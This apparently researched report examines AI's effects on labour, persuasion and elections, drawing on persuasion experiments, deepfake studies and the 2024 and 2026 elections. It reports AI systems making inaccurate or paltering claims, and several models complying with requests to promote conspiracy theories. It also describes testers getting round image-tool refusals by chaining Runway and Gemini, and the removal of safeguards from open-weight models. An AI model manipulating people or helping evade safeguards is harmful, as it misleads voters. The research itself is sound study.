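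| Test | Date of estimate | How far open-weight models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| General capability index | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General capability index | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cybersecurity (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The later figures are larger, but they come from different tests, so they don't show that the gap is widening. AISI's estimate was lower than its previous one of 6 to 10 months. Public tests may overstate the abilities of open-weight models, perhaps because developers can prepare for them. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones.

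A lot of progress can also happen in a few months. The four-month lag in May was about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's index. Anyone who wants to run a million copies of a free model also still needs enough chips to run them.

### Have workers already lost bargaining power?

A November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, described in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to a lack of hiring rather than to layoffs. They suspect AI, but say that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed.

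Payroll records show more clearly which workers are missing out. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed millions of US workers up to June 2026. Total employment in the sample had risen by about 6% since November 2022, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

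The declines were mostly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them work. The gap remained when the team excluded technology companies or accounted for interest rates, but it shrank when they accounted for education, and some of it began before ChatGPT was released. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore present the results as an early warning, not proof that AI is the cause.

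New graduates show a similar pattern. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) scored each college subject by how exposed its graduates' usual jobs are to AI. According to the US Census Bureau's summary of the paper, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points for the most exposed graduates, and their earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

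A loss of bargaining power should affect pay as well as hiring, but the evidence on pay conflicts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers were adjusting headcount rather than base pay. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) instead found that real wage growth fell by 6.7% in highly exposed occupations after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. They compared whole occupations, so their averages could hide a fall in hiring among the young, but that wouldn't explain the disagreement about pay.

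Workers' share of income has fallen. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) quotes official figures that put it at 63.9% in early 2000 and 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) says that workers' bargaining position has worsened markedly in the last five years.

But the decline began in 2001, according to a Federal Reserve official's speech covered in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). The share has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, so most of the fall happened before ChatGPT existed. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports an economist's view that recent productivity gains also predate AI. Workers may well have lost bargaining power, but these figures don't show that AI is the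 reason.

The evidence supports the political part of the argument even less. None of these studies measures whether governments have become less responsive to workers. A graduate who can't find a first job loses income and experience, but the government still needs taxes from everyone who does work.

### What could keep power dispersed?

Rivals have so far caught up with each leading model fairly quickly. Interconnects counts four substantial providers of closed models and many more of open ones, though users gravitate to the few most successful. Prices for a given ability can also fall fast. The Decoder reports that open-weight models now match the cyber skills that closed models had four months earlier, at a fraction of the cost. In July 2026 the investor Tunguz calculated that the cheapest leading open-weight model cost about 90% less to use than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, although the typical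 one cost only about 15% less.

Cheap AI weakens the companies that sell it. That is a good reply to Drago and Laine's fear that a few owners will collect most of the income, but a poor one to Kulveit and colleagues, because cheap AI also makes workers cheaper to replace. A shopkeeper who can choose among ten AI suppliers has more power over each of them and less need for a clerk. Antitrust law has the same limitation. Courts can block a merger or break up a dominant company, but fifty small AI companies could replace clerks as readily as five large ones.

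Taxes could address both problems, as long as voters keep control of them. Gene Sperling, who advised three US presidents, wants to use revenue from AI-driven productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services, according to Irwin and Brown. He prefers this to cash payments because workers can demand better terms when jobs are plentiful. People in these jobs would still depend on the government for pay, but they could strike, unlike people who live on a state income.

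For the pessimists to be right, AI would have to replace people in most kinds of work, including physical work, faster than new jobs appear. Most of the income would have to go to a few owners or to businesses that need hardly any people. Elections would also have to stop protecting citizens once their labour no longer mattered, and this condition has the least evidence. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores how human-level AI might concentrate the global economy and break democratic institutions, but calls this a *tail risk*, an unlikely outcome that would be very damaging.

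The optimists are right only if people remain worth employing alongside AI, or if voters secure a lasting claim on AI's profits while governments still need voters' taxes and cooperation. Competition between AI companies isn't enough. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, company taxes supplied an average of 11.5% of revenue across the countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. A rise in the share from company taxes towards those levels would show that governments were becoming less dependent on their citizens' work, though Norway's example suggests that a strong democracy can survive this.

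## How persuasive is AI, and does tailoring messages to individuals help?

Mass manipulation would make it harder for voters to protect themselves from a powerful government or company, because they can do so only if they can make up their own minds. Researchers can test part of this scenario by having AI argue with thousands of volunteers and measuring how much their opinions change.

### How a persuasion experiment works

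Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can raise support for nuclear power. They ask 2,000 people to rate their support from 0 to 100, then split them at random into two groups. The *treatment group* chats with an AI that argues for nuclear power, while the *control group* chats with one about an unrelated subject, such as cooking. Everyone then rates their support again. If the treatment group's average is now 58 and the control group's is 50, the persuasive effect is 8 percentage points.

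Random assignment should make the two groups similar in age, politics and everything else. The control group also accounts for changes unrelated to the AI's arguments, since some people give a different answer simply because they have had ten minutes to think.

An average effect of 8 points might mean that everyone moved by 8 points, or that a tenth of them moved by 80 and the rest didn't move at all. It doesn't mean that 8% of people changed sides. Some researchers instead report the rise in the share of people who support a policy, which can be a much bigger number if many people start near the middle. To find out whether a change lasts, researchers ask the same people again weeks or months later.

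### What makes a chatbot persuasive?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments in which a total of 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The issues came from a list of 707, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message it had written, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive.

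The team then looked for what makes some chatbots more persuasive than others.

| Change | Gain in persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of the same size | 3.5 |
| A reward model picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| The same method on leading commercial models | 0.6 |
| Telling the AI to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
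| Giving the AI personal information about the user | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o differed only in their *post-training*, the training that follows the text-prediction stage. The team also did its own post-training, using 56,283 conversations to train a reward model to predict how far each reply would shift the user's opinion. At every turn the AI wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked one. This raised a small Llama model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, matching the older GPT-4o. Training models to imitate 9,000 especially persuasive conversations made no clear difference. Overall, post-training increased persuasiveness by up to 51%, and prompting increased it by up to 27%.

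Some strategies that psychologists recommend did worse than a plain instruction to be persuasive. One was *moral reframing*, or presenting a case in terms of the listener's own values. Another was *deep canvassing*, in which the persuader asks about the listener's experiences and listens without judging. Prompting the AI to provide facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction.

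Conversations with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive. Each additional claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation between experimental conditions and 75% among the commercial models. This doesn't prove that the claims themselves caused the effect, since a prompt that produces more of them may also change the AI's tone and the length of its replies.

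### The cost in accuracy

The changes that made the AI more persuasive usually made it less accurate too. Hackenburg and colleagues had a language model with web search rate 466,769 claims, after checking that its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% as accurate. But when the team told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The team also estimated that an AI combining all the most persuasive options would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, but nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

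A reward model that predicts changes of opinion is another incomplete proxy, because it doesn't reward telling the truth. Using it on the open models lowered their accuracy by about 2 points.

However, false claims didn't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it did not become more persuasive. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether false claims help persuade people. The researchers think errors may be a by-product of producing so many claims.

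### Voters and campaign advertisements

In a *Nature* paper published on the same day as the *Science* article, Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues tested whether AI can persuade voters. Before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans chatted with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The participants knew it would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on both papers, Vargiu and Nai (2025) put the gain for the candidate the AI supported at 2 to 3 points out of 100, more than the average political advertisement achieves.

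The AI persuaded opponents more than existing supporters. It moved Trump supporters almost 4 points towards Harris, and in similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland it moved opposing voters by up to 10 points. The Star's *Studies* (2025) quotes Rand saying that about one in ten respondents in those two countries switched when asked how they would vote that day. In a Massachusetts experiment on a ballot proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, effects also reached double figures. AI may have less influence when people have already heard a choice debated for years, as Americans had with Trump.

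Lin and colleagues told the AI to stick to facts, and most of its claims were accurate. But in all three countries, it made more inaccurate claims when it argued for candidates on the right.

Earlier comparisons of AI with advertising mostly used figures from separate studies with different participants and methods. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared the two more directly as part of two experiments with 19,145 people. Some participants watched a 30- to 60-second video in favour of letting immigrants without legal status pay the lower college fees that state residents pay. Others discussed the proposal with one of four AI models. The video raised the share of supporters by 13.5 points and the AI by 20.3. On the minimum wage, the AI shifted opinion by 13.6 points and an advertisement by an estimated 5.9. This second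 comparison is less reliable because the video failed to load and the researchers had to estimate its effect by adjusting a figure from an earlier study.

These effects look larger than those in the British experiments partly because they count supporters, so a person who moves from "neutral" to "somewhat agree" counts as a full convert. The conversations also lasted longer than the video, and the AI typically wrote more than 600 words in each. The results therefore suggest what a campaign could gain by getting someone to talk to a chatbot, not that a chatbot's arguments are better than an advertiser's of the same length.

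Chen and colleagues also found that telling the AI to use facts doesn't always make it more persuasive. They used the same wording as the British team, but across the four models the instruction brought no clear gain. GPT-4.1's effect fell from 17.1 points with a plain prompt to 12.7 with the factual one.

### Can expert humans still do better?

Until recently, the best summary of the evidence was that AI and people were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with a total of 17,422 participants. The pooled difference was 0.02 standard deviations (*Hedges' g*) in the AI's favour, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. However, results varied widely between the studies, three of which used models from the GPT-3 family. The search for studies ended in May 2025.

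*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared newer models with much stronger human opponents. Its four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations, in which the people being persuaded did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The human persuaders included debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four of them were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

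| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 7 days' notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

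The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them. It also showed how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's opinion, and what the AI would have written at any point. The debaters then wrote longer messages with more claims, but the improvement in their results was too small to distinguish from chance.

The coached debaters matched the AI only when the researchers made it write messages of about the same length and at about the same speed as a debater's. The AI normally sent about 294 words in under a second, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. Under these limits, the number of checkable claims the AI made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Because the researchers limited length and speed together, the test can't separate their effects, but it suggests that the AI won by saying more rather than by choosing its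 words better. That advantage may be smaller in speech, because listeners can't take in words that quickly.

The AI also outperformed the canvassers at raising small donations. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6 pence a person over the control group, while the AI increased them by 21.3 pence. But giving away part of a £1 bonus is a much easier decision than agreeing to a monthly payment, and canvassers might do better face to face.

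### How much of the effect lasts?

After a month, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained in the 2025 *Science* experiments, and about a third remained in Lin and colleagues' election study. Hackenburg and colleagues' contest between AI and human experts had the longest follow-up. In September 2026, 2,782 participants rated the same issues again, typically ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later.

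A lasting shift of 2 points from one short chat is still remarkable and hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers. But someone who wanted to change a population's opinions permanently would probably have to keep talking to people. The researchers did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or whether people grow tired of them.

Participants in such studies are also paid for their time, so these experiments don't show whether anyone could get busy people to spend ten minutes or more discussing politics with a chatbot.

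### Does tailoring help?

In the most worrying version of the scenario, AI uses what it knows about each person to choose the message, a practice called *personalisation* or *microtargeting*. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) describe a possible "manipulation machine" that would target individual vulnerabilities without human help. AI makes it cheaper to tailor messages, but researchers disagree about how much more persuasive tailoring makes them.

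The best-known evidence that tailoring helps comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), in which Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues arranged 600 short online debates, some between two people and some between a person and GPT-4. In half of them, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, its odds of moving people towards its side were 81.2% higher than those of a human opponent without it. This means that, leaving out ties, GPT-4 was more persuasive than the human 64.4% of the time (1.812/2.812). The same information did not detectably help human debaters.

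The 81.2% compares GPT-4 using personal information with a human, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of tailoring. GPT-4 without personal information already had 21.9% higher odds than a human, though this difference could easily be chance. A fairer estimate for tailoring alone is 1.812/1.219 ≈ 1.49, or 49% higher odds, a result that only just passed the usual test of statistical significance (*P* = 0.04). *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites the 81.2% as the benefit of tailoring and calls the importance of personalisation a consensus.

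Other studies have found little or no benefit:

- Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 write political messages for individual readers. The messages persuaded people, but not detectably more than generic ones did.
- Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored messages nor interactive ones were clearly more persuasive than a generic message.
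- In the 2025 *Science* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods of personalisation. The average gain was 0.43 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64, and no method gained more than 1 point in any of the experiments.

Hölbling and colleagues' meta-analysis can't settle whether tailoring makes AI messages more persuasive, because only one of its 12 estimates, from Salvi and colleagues, involves tailoring.

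One likely reason for the different results is how much the AI could say. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of a debate. Suppose there are ten arguments for a policy, and each person would find just one of them convincing. An AI that can make only one argument, chosen at random, will convince one person in ten. If personal information lets it pick the right argument 30% of the time, it will convince three in ten. But an AI that can make all ten arguments will convince everyone, with or without personal information. A chatbot in a long conversation can also respond to what people tell it about themselves, so even the "untailored" version adapts to some extent.

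This can't be the whole explanation, because Hackenburg and Margetts found no benefit even in single messages. Chance may account for some of the difference. Salvi and colleagues ran 150 debates with tailored GPT-4 and 150 without tailoring, and small studies that find a significant effect often overestimate its size. Their participants also had to argue for an assigned side, which tended to harden their opinions. Tailored GPT-4 may have been better at overcoming that resistance, which hardly arises when someone chats with an AI.

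The kind of information the AI has about a person could also matter, though the evidence so far doesn't suggest that more information makes it more persuasive. Salvi and colleagues gave GPT-4 six basic facts about each person. In the *Science* experiments, the AI could also use people's initial opinions and their explanations of them, yet the benefit of tailoring was tiny. None of these experiments gave the AI years of someone's private messages or purchases.

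In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), messages tailored to the recipient raised more money for charity than generic ones in one experiment but not in another. Messages tailored to a different kind of person from the recipient did worse than generic ones in both. A campaign that guesses people's characteristics from poor data could therefore lose support by personalising its messages.

*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) also describes mixed evidence: messages that match people's personalities or values can do better than generic ones, but large studies find little added value. The best current estimate is that tailoring helps slightly. A half-point gain might decide a very close vote, but a campaign would gain several times as much by getting people to have a conversation instead of reading a message.

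### Does persuasion by facts count as manipulation?

Changing many people's minds, as a good teacher does, counts as manipulation only if the means are deceptive or covert. One way to check is to ask whether an argument would still work if listeners knew who was behind it, what that person wanted and what the argument left out. Lin and colleagues' participants knew that the AI was trying to persuade them, and many still moved towards its candidate. Where its claims were accurate and balanced, that looks like ordinary persuasion.

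In *Language models are persuasive*, the psychologist Tom Stafford argues that the results are a good sign for human reason. He says there are no magic words that control people. The AI persuades the way anyone else does, with evidence and argument, and psychological tricks work less well than relevant facts. He expects people to hear the other side too, especially during an election. If chatbots start lying, he thinks people will stop trusting them and no longer be persuaded by them. He points out that people have been able to fill books with lies for thousands of years, but this hasn't let them persuade anyone of whatever they like.

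Stafford wrote in December 2025 that chatbots were nowhere near superhuman at persuasion. They have since beaten champion debaters, but largely by supplying more information faster, which fits his account of how they persuade.

His argument is weaker for false claims because it depends on people noticing them. In the contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and whether listeners thought the persuader had lied (a correlation of 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The researchers also don't know why making more claims is more persuasive. People may be weighing each claim, which would reflect well on human reasoning, or they may assume that a long list of reasons means a strong case.

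Conspiracy theories are a harder test because most of them are false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. A version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed lowered belief by 12.1 points out of 100 when it argued against the theory and raised it by 13.6 points when it argued for it, a difference small enough to be chance. The standard version of GPT-4o was about as effective in both directions. Participants' trust in AI also rose more after the AI promoted a conspiracy theory than after it argued against one. This is the opposite of what Stafford predicts, though participants hadn't yet learned that the AI had misled them.

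Some of the findings do support him. After a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief fell below its starting level. When the AI argued against a theory, 16% of people changed their belief by at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. In a later experiment with newer models, participants became much less willing to share posts supporting a conspiracy theory after the AI argued against the theory, but only slightly more willing after it argued in favour. AI could therefore be useful against false rumours, and *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to theories about events still in progress.

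Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate information hardly affected its ability to argue against a conspiracy theory, but it cut the effect of arguing in favour from 11.9 points to 4.6. In 15% of those conversations in favour, the AI failed to argue for the theory at all, and it often argued against it instead. This helps explain the earlier result that inventing facts gave a Llama model no advantage. Ordinary policy questions usually have plenty of true material on both sides, so a persuader has little need to lie, whereas someone defending a false theory has much less true material to use.

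The remaining 4.6 points matter because they came mostly from true statements. Misleading people with true statements is called *paltering*. A chatbot could, for example, accurately describe real cases of secret government experiments while leaving out that nothing connects them to the vapour trails behind aircraft. Each claim would pass a fact-check, but the conclusion would be false. Rand says of elections in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission". Paltering is manipulation because it works only while the listener doesn't know what has been left out.

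For that reason, accuracy alone can't guarantee that people are reasoning well. In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in *Science*, Argyle points out that persuasion by the better argument works only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. Stafford assumes that people will eventually hear the other side's arguments. That is likely in a lively election campaign but much less so for someone who gets most of their political information from one chatbot.

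Differences between models show that developers can reduce the danger. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to promote conspiracy theories, it usually argued against them instead, and belief fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. But one developer's safeguards don't restrict people who use another model. Anyone with the skills to train a small open-weight model can remove its safeguards, and the British experiments suggest that such a model can be about as persuasive as GPT-4o was in 2024.

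## Has AI-made disinformation changed elections or public opinion?

Nobody has yet shown that AI-made disinformation changed enough votes to decide an election. Chatbots can shift opinions by several points in experiments, but the participants had agreed to take part, whereas an *influence operation* (an organised, usually covert campaign to shape a target population's opinions) has to find its own audience.

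### From a message to a vote

To change a vote, a campaign has to make a message and get people to see and believe it. The new belief then has to last until election day and matter enough to change how they vote.

AI has made political messages very cheap to produce. Paying human canvassers $20 an hour to hold nine-minute conversations with a million voters would cost $3 million. A chatbot that uses 10,000 tokens per conversation, at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, would cost $10,000. But even $3 million is a small sum in American politics. Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) put advertising for the 2026 midterm elections at more than $7 billion. Finding a million voters who will talk to a stranger for nine minutes is harder than paying for the conversations.

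In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan call distribution the key bottleneck for influence operations, because AI makes false content cheaper to create but no cheaper to distribute. That is slightly too strong. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook engineer quoted in Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), points out that propagandists can keep rewording a post until some versions get past a platform's moderators, though this doesn't ensure that anyone reads them.

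A rough calculation shows how much the bottleneck matters. Suppose a conversation moves people by 10 points, the campaign reaches 2% of voters, and 40% of the effect lasts until they vote:

overall shift = 10 × 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.08 points

Reaching 2% of the roughly 155 million Americans who voted in 2024 would take about 3 million conversations. The result is an average over all voters and does not account for any opposing campaign.

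A shift of 0.08 points could decide only an extremely close election, even if it meant that 0.08% of voters switched from one candidate to the other. That assumption is generous, because many people's support can rise by 10 points without changing how they vote. Each switch subtracts a vote from one candidate and adds one to the other, so the gap between them would change by 0.16 points. In Florida in 2000, George W. Bush beat Al Gore by 537 votes out of nearly 6 million. A shift of this size would have moved about 4,800 voters, far more than Gore needed. In Georgia in 2020, Joe Biden won by about 0.24 points, so the same shift would not have reversed the result.

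| Change to the example | Calculation | Overall shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 × 2% × 40% | 0.08 |
| Voters already know the candidates well | 3 × 2% × 40% | 0.024 |
| The conversations happen just before the vote, so nothing fades | 10 × 2% × 100% | 0.2 |
| All 3 million conversations are with the 30 million or so voters in swing states | 10 × 10% × 40% | 0.4 |
| The campaign reaches a fifth of all voters | 10 × 20% × 40% | 0.8 |

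Perfect timing can multiply the effect by at most 2.5, while reach could in theory grow fiftyfold. An equally persuasive opponent who reaches half as many people would halve each figure, and one who reaches just as many would reduce it to zero.

AI-made disinformation may change behaviour even less than it changes beliefs. An analysis in Government Technology argues that new information usually changes people's beliefs only a little, and that these small changes rarely affect what they do. In a national election, any single message also competes with the state of the economy, party loyalty and many other influences.

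### What happened in 2024

More than half the world's population lived in countries that held national elections in 2024, and many commentators expected a flood of deepfakes. Kapoor and Narayanan examined all 78 cases in *WIRED* magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. Those 39 included parodies, chatbots' mistakes and open uses of the technology. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis used a clone of his voice to read out typed messages when he met voters.

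Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that, without AI, content similar to each of the 39 deceptive cases would have cost at most a few hundred dollars to make. In India, someone made the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi appear to predict victory for his rival by cutting the word "not" from a video. Fact-checkers in the United States found such *cheap fakes*, made with ordinary editing or actors, seven times as often as AI-made ones.

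The most notorious American case was a phone message that used a clone of President Biden's voice to tell people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. According to Calvet-Bademunt, it reached up to 20,000 voters. A human impersonator could have recorded the same message, and it is unclear whether anyone stayed at home because of it. NPR (2024) reported that Indonesia's Golkar party used AI to make a video of Suharto, a dictator who died in 2008, endorsing its candidates. His son-in-law, whom Golkar supported, won the presidency soon afterwards. The video can't have misled many people into thinking Suharto was alive, and his son-in-law's victory doesn't show that it gained any votes.

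Simon and Altay's *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) reviewed the evidence and concluded that people had overestimated AI's influence on election results, and that traditional sources of influence had mattered more. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, found no significant evidence that AI had altered results in the European elections it studied, including those in Britain and France.

Kapoor and Narayanan's cost comparison works well for a single fake video but less well for thousands of simultaneous conversations, which no campaign could hold for a few hundred dollars without AI. Their 78 cases also include only those that someone noticed and recorded. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* describes the American evidence as glimpses, though these too suggested that few people had used AI to deceive voters in the general election. Linzer and Harper (2025),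 in *Countdown to the Midterms*, warned against mistaking the calm of 2024 for stability. The evidence from 2024 is good reason to reject the most alarming predictions about that year, but it provides little information about later models.

### Romania's annulled election

Suspected online manipulation led a court to annul one election, Romania's 2024 presidential vote. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom most polls had put in single figures, won the first round on 24 November with about 23% of the vote. The Constitutional Court annulled the whole election on 6 December, two days before the run-off.

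Romanian intelligence documents, which the president had declassified two days earlier, described a coordinated campaign on TikTok. They reported that about 25,000 accounts had become very active shortly before the vote, and that one user had paid $381,000 to people who promoted Georgescu. Georgescu had declared no campaign spending. The court cited undeclared funding and the non-transparent use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence.

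The documents gave good reason to suspect coordination and hidden payments. They did not show that AI had written the posts or made the videos, which paid influencers and human-run accounts could have produced without it. The court's mention of AI could also refer to TikTok's recommendation system, which uses AI to choose which videos people see but does not create disinformation. No one established how many votes the campaign won for Georgescu. Many Romanians were angry with the established parties and may have supported him anyway.

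The source of the campaign's funding is also less clear than early reports of Russian interference suggested. Romanian journalists later reported that the tax authority had traced part of the online promotion to a campaign that was funded by the National Liberal Party, a governing party, and apparently ended up helping Georgescu. The authorities barred him from the repeat election in May 2025, which the centrist Nicușor Dan won. The manipulation therefore affected the outcome mainly through the court's response to it. A hostile government that wanted to discredit Romanian democracy might have been satisfied with that, even if the manipulation changed few votes.

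### The American midterms of 2026

AI-made campaign advertisements became common in the United States two years later. According to Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), the project's researchers found them by following news reports, searching for advertisements with an AI disclaimer and looking for signs of AI in the ones they already tracked. They had found 33 by May 2026 and 164 by early September.

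By October the count had reached 220 and spending was at least $137 million, according to *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026). Xinhua puts spending for the 2024 elections at $50,000. After the vote, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reported a higher total and noted that 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups.

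These totals are probably too low, because no federal law requires campaigns to disclose their use of AI. In September, 69% of the advertisements on the Wesleyan list carried no disclaimer. But the list doesn't measure deception, because it also includes advertisements that AI had only enhanced. Some were plainly deceptive or at least inflammatory, such as one that showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". The known AI advertisements cost $187 million, less than 3% of the $7 billion that campaigns had spent by late October.

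Republicans lost heavily on 3 November. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, notes that James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won his Senate race in Texas. Republican strategists told her that campaigns were still learning how to use AI in advertising.

Talarico won, so the deepfakes probably didn't have an overwhelming effect, but they may have had a small one, since he might have won by more without them. The president's party also usually loses seats in midterm elections, whatever advertisements it runs. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare similar voters who did and didn't see the advertisements, ideally with the viewers chosen at random. No such study of the 2026 vote appears to have come out by early December. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026), published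 two weeks after the vote, describes research on what people ask chatbots and how accurate the answers are, but not on whether AI changed any votes.

Other research examined how easily people could make fakes for such a campaign. The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University's law school, tested popular chatbots and image generators between February and August 2026 and repeated some of the tests in October. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026), written by one of the researchers, describes the results. All six chatbots declined to endorse false claims about rigged voting machines or mass voter fraud, even when the testers pressed them. But every image, video and audio tool tested produced convincing fakes, including a government memo that reported millions of ineligible voters.

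Some refusals were easy to get round. When the team asked a tool from the video company Runway for a picture of someone tampering with postal ballots, it drew ordinary letters instead. The team then gave the picture to Google's Gemini, which changed the letters to ballots. Within a few months, some safeguards had become stricter and others weaker. By October, ChatGPT was answering such requests with cartoons, while Meta AI made a fake executive order that it had refused to make in April. These tests confirm that disinformation is no longer very hard to make, but they don't measure whether anyone would see or believe it.

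### Invented journalists and undetected operations

Influence operations can solve the distribution problem by using outlets that already have an audience. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped an Iranian effort to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. According to Ahmed, the operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write their articles. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said the articles seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish.

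Readers may trust a local newspaper more than an unknown account, and the newspaper already has readers. AI made the reporters and their writing believable to editors. But a published story may not be widely read, and Ahmed gives no evidence that the articles changed opinions.

The number of posts is a poor measure of influence. During the 2016 American election, for example, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, ran Twitter accounts that posed as Americans. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, cite research which found that 1% of users saw 70% of this material, and that it had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. This fits Kapoor and Narayanan's view that misinformation mostly reaches people who already agree with it.

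In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the use of AI for manipulation as documented but not widespread. They consider its use in influence operations confirmed, and think it has probably helped keep the level of such activity high. They also call for more research under realistic conditions, including on the systems that decide what people see on social media.

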